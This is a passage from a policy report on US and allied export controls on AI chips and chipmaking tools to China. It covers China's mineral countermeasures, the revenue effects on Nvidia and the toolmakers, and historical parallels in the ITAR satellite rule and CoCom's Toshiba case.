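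The critics' strongest evidence comes from the market for chipmaking machines. Chinese fabs that once bought almost everything abroad now have a strong reason to try local tools and help the makers improve them. Hindustan Times argues that the MATCH Act would speed up this shift while doing little to slow China. It cites a lithography specialist who expects that if ASML had to stop servicing its machines, a Chinese company would hire ASML's local staff and take the machines apart to learn from them.

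Which of the two views is right depends largely on the period considered. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030. Even Liang, who is optimistic about Chinese chips, thinks the capacity shortage will take about five years to ease. The data therefore support the controls fairly strongly for the rest of this decade. In the 2030s, China may have its own lithography machines and a way of stacking logic dies that makes up for older technology, both developed partly because of the controls.

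### China's controls on minerals

China has responded by restricting materials that the allies need. In July 2023, days after the Dutch government published its rules on DUV machines, Beijing announced that exporters would need licences for gallium and germanium. It banned exports of both to the United States in December 2024, a day after Washington tightened its controls on machines and memory. China refines nearly all the world's new gallium, which goes into power electronics and the lasers that carry data between servers. Germanium goes into optical fibre.

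The direct cost of losing these two metals would be modest. The US Geological Survey estimated in 2024 that a complete Chinese ban on exporting both could reduce American output by $3.4 billion, or about 0.01% of GDP. Rare earths are a more serious problem. They go into the magnets of precision motors, and toolmakers use one of them, yttrium, to protect the inside of etching machines from the etching gases. China began to require licences for seven rare earths in April 2025 in response to American tariffs, so not all of its mineral controls are a response to the chip controls.

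In October 2025 China announced an export rule modelled on America's. Foreign-made goods would need a Chinese licence if listed Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of their value, and officials would review exports for advanced chip production case by case. For a $60 million scanner, $60,000 of these materials would be enough to require a licence. The corresponding American threshold for sales to China is generally 25%.

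Three weeks later, Trump and Xi reached a truce. China suspended the October rule for a year, along with its ban on gallium and germanium exports to the United States. In return, the United States suspended for a year a new rule that had extended its Entity List to companies at least half owned by listed companies. Without that rule, a listed Chinese company can more easily buy American technology through a subsidiary. China's control of mineral supplies thus led the United States to relax its export controls, which may matter more than any shortage the mineral controls have caused.

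The allies can reduce this pressure by building mines, refineries and stockpiles outside China, the kind of project the Pax Silica Fund is supposed to support. Gallium is mostly a by-product of aluminium refining, so new supply mainly requires equipment at existing refineries and a buyer willing to pay more than the Chinese price. Rare-earth separation capacity takes longer to build because few companies outside China have the skills. Until these supplies exist, each new chip control carries some risk that Beijing will withhold materials that allied toolmakers need.

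## Sales records and older export controls: what firms lose

Governments control chip exports to keep a technological lead, so controls that weakened the companies holding that lead would partly defeat their own purpose. Company accounts show what those companies have lost since 2022. Older controls, especially the American rules on satellites from 1999 to 2014, show what can happen over a longer period.

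### How a control could weaken the companies it covers

The usual warning is that a country that imposes export controls will lose part of its lead after some years. A company that lost its Chinese customers would have less money for research, while foreign rivals would fill the orders and use the profits to improve their own products. Customers elsewhere, worried that Washington might interrupt their supplies too, would replace American parts with foreign ones, which the industry calls designing out.

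Several of these effects depend on what allies do. Suppose an American and an allied toolmaker each sell $10 billion of similar machines a year, including $2 billion to China. Half of each sale is gross profit, which has to pay for research.

| | American gross profit | Allied gross profit | Chinese orders left unfilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| No control | $5bn | $5bn | None |
| Only the US controls, and the ally takes the orders | $4bn | $6bn | None |
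| Both countries control | $4bn | $4bn | $4bn |
| Both control, and other customers buy the machines | $5bn | $5bn | $4bn |

If the United States acts alone, the allied company earns 50% more gross profit than its American rival, and China still gets its machines. If both countries act, neither company gains an advantage over the other. The allied company also has less reason to remove American parts from its machines, because its own government would forbid the sale to China anyway.

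Coordination does not remove the threat from Chinese toolmakers, who can now compete for $4 billion of orders. It also does not replace the lost sales, which the companies can make up only if other customers want the machines. Their recent results depend largely on that demand.

### American suppliers of blacklisted Chinese companies

The most careful study of these losses is *Securing Technological Leadership* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. It collects the dates on which the US government added Chinese organisations to its export control lists, chiefly the Entity List, and uses a commercial database of business relationships to identify their American suppliers. Its share-price sample covers 156 suppliers between 2010 and 2022, and its sample of company accounts covers 655 firms, of which 126 were affected.

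The study compared each affected supplier with American companies of similar size in the same industry that also exported to China, but not to a listed customer. Tariffs or a Chinese slowdown would have hit both groups, so they are less likely to explain a difference between them. The comparison covers the three years before a customer's listing and the three years after.

| Outcome for affected suppliers | Change |
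|---|---|
| Relationships ended with Chinese customers not on the lists | Up 50–75% |
| New Chinese customers | Down 60–68% |
| Revenue | Down 8.6% |
| Operating profit | Down by about 25% of its average |
| Employees | Down 6.6% |
| Capital spending | No significant change |

So the suppliers gave up more Chinese business than the law required. Crosignani and colleagues think the suppliers feared that unlisted customers would pass goods on to listed ones or soon be listed themselves.

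Suppliers' share prices fell by 2.5% more than market movements would predict, mostly within a few days of the announcement. The suppliers lost an average of $857 million each in market value, or about $130 billion in total. Confidential bank records on 71 affected borrowers show that banks also cut their term loans to these companies, charged them higher interest and lent for shorter periods, but did not change their credit lines.

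The suppliers did not make up for the loss by finding new customers in the United States or allied countries. They had as many American customers as before, and the share of customers in the European Union or in a group of Asian allies (Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and Australia) did not rise significantly. The study counts customers rather than dollars, so it would not detect increased sales to existing customers. But total revenue fell, so any such increase cannot have made up for the loss.

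Listed Chinese companies adjusted faster. They replaced American suppliers with Chinese ones and kept about the same total number of suppliers. Non-American companies that already supplied them earned more revenue after the listings, and the effect was stronger for those in countries allied with the United States. This pattern matches the second row of the invented example and is the best statistical evidence that controls cost American firms more when allies don't join them.

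Crosignani and colleagues may overstate the harm to suppliers because of how they selected cases. For the results on accounts and customers, they kept only cases in which a customer's first listing was also the one that hurt the supplier's share price most, which removed 17 of 156 cases. They report similar but less precise results with those cases included, so the effect is probably real, though its size is uncertain.

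The larger difficulty is applying the study to AI chips. It covers bans across many industries on particular customers, such as Huawei, and nearly all of its accounts predate both the October 2022 chip controls and the boom in AI spending. It also reports capital spending rather than research budgets, so it does not test whether lost sales reduce research spending, which is the step in the argument that matters most for keeping a lead.

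CSIS's *Back & Forth 5*, a reply to one of the study's authors, accepts that controls reduce companies' sales. It argues that the important measure is their position relative to competitors, and that the real danger is a foreign rival that undercuts the controls and helps China reach the frontier. The study's finding about non-American suppliers supports this. But the finding does not show that the losses are harmless, because a company can keep pace with its rivals and still fall short of its own plans.

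CSIS's *Collateral Damage* reaches similar conclusions about lost revenue, but it relies on the New York Fed's results and advice from industry experts, so it is not independent confirmation. CEPA's *US China Tech Controls Face Problematic Diagnosis* cites a separate study, which found that controls on dual-use technology between 2007 and 2019 led Chinese technology manufacturers to produce more high-quality innovations. If the same is true of chips, the damage to American firms would come when Chinese companies start to compete for customers abroad, too late for a three-year comparison to detect.

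### Nvidia's sales in China

Nvidia's revenue from China grew after the first controls because it sold slower chips made for that market, and fell only after the US required a licence to export the H20. The figures below come from NVIDIA's *Segment Information* (2026) and its report for the quarter to April (NVIDIA, 2026).

| Period | From Chinese customers | Total revenue | Chinese share |
|---|---|---|---|
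| Year to January 2024 | $12.3bn | $60.9bn | 20% |
| Year to January 2025 | $25.0bn | $130.5bn | 19% |
| Year to January 2026 | $19.7bn | $215.9bn | 9% |
| Quarter to April 2026 | $4.6bn | $81.6bn | 6% |

Nvidia assigns revenue by the location of the customer's headquarters. It adopted this method only in late 2025, so older figures are not comparable. Bullfincher's *NVIDIA Corporation's Revenue by Region* gives revenue from China as $17.1 billion for the year to January 2025, compared with $25.0 billion under the new method. It gives $5.8 billion for the year to January 2023, which includes the first months of the controls. Either way, revenue from China at least doubled in the two years after October 2022.

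That licence requirement, imposed in April 2025, cost Nvidia the most. The company could not ship $2.5 billion of orders that quarter and expected to lose another $8 billion in the next, according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia's Hopper GPUs are now dead to the Chinese market*. It also took a $4.5 billion charge for surplus stock and purchase commitments, because it could not easily sell the chip outside China. Under a stable rule, Nvidia would not have ordered the parts and would have avoided much of that charge.

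Even so, total revenue rose by 65% that year. In the quarter to October 2026 it reached $115.8 billion, twice as much as a year earlier. Licensed chips from the older Hopper generation, which includes the H200, brought in $2.4 billion from China, about 2% of the total, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*. Nvidia then stopped shipping them without giving a reason.

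American controls explain only part of this decline. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reports that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not let them in. Nvidia had probably not yet counted most of those as sales, because $2.4 billion across 600,000 chips would be only $4,000 each. Even if Washington lifted all its restrictions, Nvidia would still need Beijing's permission to sell.

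Nvidia's loss in the year to January 2026 was well below $29 billion, and may have consisted mostly of the H20 stock and disrupted orders. The $29 billion figure assumes that China still provided a fifth of Nvidia's revenue and that sales elsewhere were the same, in which case Chinese customers would have spent about $49 billion instead of $19.7 billion. But Nvidia could not have made that many more chips, because packaging and memory were scarce. It would have had to take chips from other buyers, and it told investors in November 2025 that cloud GPUs were sold out.

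The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the November 2026 rule on rented computing could reduce Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44–62 billion next year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). That is roughly 10–13% of revenue at the October quarter's pace. Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, replied that unfilled orders for advanced chips would prevent any effect on total revenue. Nvidia's record over the past year makes her claim plausible while the shortage lasts, although executives have good reason to reassure investors.

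Nvidia's research spending more than doubled in two years, from $8.7 billion to $18.5 billion. In the quarter to April 2026 it was $6.3 billion, 58% higher than a year earlier. Nvidia spent $20.2 billion in the same quarter on buying back its own shares, so it has enough spare cash to pay its engineers without Chinese revenue.

Jensen Huang objects that China's protected market will strengthen its chipmakers abroad. Nvidia's accounts are not yet evidence either way, because Huawei has hardly any chips to spare for export. The damage would start to show in those accounts if Chinese chipmakers won orders in countries where Nvidia is free to sell.

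### The toolmakers

Chipmaking equipment companies depended more on China than Nvidia did, and their Chinese sales also rose after the first controls. In October 2022 Lam Research warned that the new rules would cost it $2.0–2.5 billion of revenue in 2023. Yet its Chinese revenue rose from about $5.4 billion in the year to June 2022 to about $6.3 billion in the year to June 2024. Chinese fabs were buying many machines for older process nodes, which the controls mostly allowed.

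| China's approximate share of sales | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASML | 15% | 40% | 29% |
| Tokyo Electron (years to the following March) | 24% | 40% | – |
| Applied Materials | 28% | 37% | 30% |
| Lam Research (years to June) | 31% | 42% | 34% |

China's share of sales rose more at the Dutch and Japanese companies than at the American ones, which is consistent with allies picking up some of the business that American companies had to refuse. But part of the difference has other causes. Chinese buyers hurried to get ASML's machines before the Dutch rules tightened, and weak orders elsewhere in 2023 raised China's share. The companies also calculate their figures differently. ASML's figures for 2022 and 2024, for example, cover machine sales but not servicing.

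China's share of ASML's sales is falling during a boom. China still accounted for 42% of the company's machine sales in the third quarter of 2025, down from 47% a year earlier, according to ICT Business' *ASML Expects Significant Sales Drop in China* (2025). ASML (2025) then warned that its Chinese sales would decline significantly in 2026. Eastland reports that they are now on course for about 20% of revenue.

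ASML's sales to China would fall much less in euros than as a share of its revenue. Its revenue was about €32.5 billion in 2025, so China's 29% share was worth about €9.5 billion. ASML (2026) expects revenue of €43–45 billion this year, and a fifth of that is about €8.8 billion. Chinese sales would therefore drop by less than a tenth while total revenue grows by about a third, so most of the decline in China's share would come from growth elsewhere.

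ASML also plans to make 30% more immersion DUV machines in 2027 than the 130 or so it can make this year, and it is considering a similar increase for 2028. This suggests that it doesn't expect stricter controls to leave it with unsold machines. It plans to spend about €1.2 billion on research in the third quarter of 2026, the same as it planned for the last quarter of 2025. Applied Materials increased its research budget from about $2.8 billion in fiscal 2022 to about $3.6 billion in 2025.

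The toolmakers might still have spent even more on research if the controls had not restricted their sales to China. A good part of the money they did spend came from Chinese fabs that the controls left alone, and the MATCH Act would restrict more of that business. If the boom in AI chips ended soon after the act took effect, the toolmakers could lose Chinese and other orders at the same time, which has not happened so far.

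### The American satellite rule

Commercial satellites offer a longer record. From 1976, the United States treated them mostly as weapons for export purposes, under the State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). In 1996 it moved them to the Commerce Department's more flexible rules. That year a Chinese rocket carrying an American-built satellite failed, and two American manufacturers, Loral and Hughes, allegedly helped China work out why this launch and an earlier one had gone wrong. Members of Congress feared that the advice would also improve Chinese missiles, so Congress passed a law in 1998 that returned satellites to ITAR the following year.

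The rule applied well beyond China. British and Canadian buyers needed State Department approval too, and even a minor American part could bring a foreign satellite under the rule. European manufacturers saw an opening, and in 2002 Alcatel Space of France began to market an "ITAR-free" satellite. Its successor, Thales Alenia Space, continued the line. Indosat of Indonesia ordered one, called Palapa-D, to use a cheaper Chinese rocket, according to Via Satellite's *ITAR* (2008). Com Dev, a Canadian supplier, told the magazine that it had reduced its use of American parts because licences took too long.

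Estimates of the damage vary widely. *Experts See Export Controls Harming U.S. Sales* (Via Satellite, 2006) gives CSIS figures on market share and reports the view that the rule caused only part of the decline. *Satellite-Export Curbs Hurting U.S. Makers, Study Says* (Los Angeles Times) covers a study of the Californian industry that attributed most of a $1.2 billion revenue loss in 2000 to the rule. *The Myth of "ITAR-Free"* (Hoffner, 2020) uses government figures for the early years and figures from the industry's trade association for later ones.

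| US share of satellite manufacturing | Before the fall | Low point | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSIS, in Via Satellite | 83% before 1999 | 50% | – |
| California study, in the Los Angeles Times | 75% in 1999 | 45% in 2000 | – |
| Hoffner | 63% in 1996–98 | 41% in 2002–05 | 69% in 2013 |

The sources differ by 20 percentage points on the share before the rule, so the size of the fall is uncertain, but they show that it was large. Alcatel's share rose from about 10% in 1998 to over 20% in 2004.

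Direct estimates of lost sales are more modest. A government survey published in 2007 found that companies lost $2.35 billion in foreign sales between 2003 and 2006 because of licensing problems. That was 17% of the industry's foreign sales but only about 1% of its total revenue. The Space Review puts the loss since 1999 at $2.5–6.0 billion, based partly on conversations with satellite executives. In a later survey, 257 American companies said export rules had led foreign customers to design out or avoid their products. Companies that want looser rules may overstate such losses, but they are also best placed to know why a customer left.

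### How much did the rule cause?

Hoffner argues that the standard account stops too early. The American share had nearly returned to its earlier level by 2009, and in 2013 it was higher than before the rule, although satellites were still under ITAR. William Reinsch, a former export control official who then led a trade lobby, said in 2011 that the lost market share was gone permanently (Via Satellite's *Recovering From ITAR Possibly Tough for U.S. Satellite Industry* (2011)), but he was wrong about the share of the whole market.

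The timing also weakens the case against the rule. The trade association records revenue when a satellite is launched, and manufacturers often need three years or more to build one, so customers must have ordered most of the satellites launched in 2000 before the rule took effect. If the California study counted revenue in the same way, the rule cannot explain much of that year's collapse. The whole market was also shrinking. Via Satellite (2000) reports that worldwide manufacturing revenue fell from $11.8 billion in 1998 to under $10 billion in 1999, and the telecommunications crash soon bankrupted several American satellite operators.

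The low share of 2002–05 is harder to dismiss, since it is consistent with orders that customers placed just after the change. But those orders also coincided with the telecommunications crash, so the two causes can't be separated in the figures. A recovery in market share doesn't prove that the rule was harmless either. American manufacturers might have done better still without it, and small parts makers could have permanently lost foreign customers even while the large manufacturers recovered.

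A State Department investigation found that the Spacebus 4000, the best-selling of the satellites marketed as ITAR-free, had always contained American parts. Some American suppliers, including Aeroflex of New York, had sold the parts without the necessary licences. Thales Alenia Space had given up the ITAR-free line by 2013. Designing out American parts was evidently difficult even for a large company with a strong commercial reason to do it.

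Congress agreed in a defence law for 2013 to return satellites to the Commerce Department's rules, and the change took effect in November 2014. But it kept the ban on sales to China, including sales of foreign satellites with any American content. The reform therefore eased trade with allies but did not allow Chinese launches, which most buyers of ITAR-free satellites had wanted. It also suggests that any control aimed at China could be improved fairly easily by not delaying sales to friendly customers whom the government does not mean to stop.

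### CoCom and the Toshiba case

The satellite rule was largely unilateral. During the Cold War, the allies had tried to act together through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), which they set up in 1949 and which grew to 17 members, including Japan and most of NATO. Members agreed on lists of goods to withhold from the Soviet bloc, and any member could veto another's request for an exception. But CoCom was not based on a treaty, and each government issued its own licences and investigated its own companies.

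A scandal in 1987 exposed the weakness of that arrangement. Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Japanese electronics company, had begun shipping large computer-controlled milling machines to a Leningrad shipyard in 1982, and Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned arms company, had supplied the controllers. The export papers described simpler machines that the rules allowed. American officials said the equipment helped the Soviet navy make quieter submarine propellers, though Soviet submarines had begun to get quieter before the machines arrived. The authorities learned of the sale mainly because an employee of a trading company involved in it wrote to CoCom.

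In 1988 Congress barred Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading arm from the American market for three years. It also excluded the parent company, Toshiba, from US government contracts for the same period. Japan raised its penalties for illegal exports and hired more inspectors.

Common rules kept Japanese companies from having a legal advantage over American ones, but uneven enforcement gave an advantage to companies willing to cheat. American pressure then worked because Toshiba had far more to lose in the United States than it could earn in Leningrad. ASML and Tokyo Electron are in a similar position today because they need American parts and customers.

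Holding such a coalition together is harder now. CoCom's members faced a common military enemy that bought little from them, so most companies lost few sales. China, by contrast, buys about a fifth of ASML's output even after the recent decline. CoCom lost its purpose when the Soviet Union collapsed, and its members dissolved it in 1994. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which replaced it two years later, gives no member a veto over another's exports.

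### Why AI chips are a different case

European manufacturers already built comparable satellites in the 1990s, so a customer who disliked American licensing could order one from France. A company in Singapore or Saudi Arabia that wants to train a large model cannot buy an equivalent of Nvidia's best chips from Europe. Google's and Amazon's chips are also American designs, and Huawei cannot meet demand even within China.

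Designing out American technology would also be much harder for chips than for satellites. The satellite rule depended on American parts, which a manufacturer could try to replace. A chip designer could escape the foreign direct product rule only by using a fab without American tools, and no advanced fab outside China is trying to do without them. Most allies also need no licence for AI chips, so they have less reason to try than Com Dev had. That could change if Washington brought back worldwide limits like those in the AI Diffusion rule.

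Market conditions matter most. Satellite manufacturers lost orders in a shrinking market, and the suppliers in the New York Fed study struggled to find new customers. Nvidia has had more orders than it can fill, so a chip it cannot sell to China soon goes to another buyer. A few years of oversupply would make Nvidia's position much more like that of the other firms.

The change would probably affect toolmakers first, because most of them, unlike ASML, have close foreign rivals. If the US banned exports of etching machines and Japan did not, the ban would be much more like the satellite rule than a joint ban on EUV machines would.
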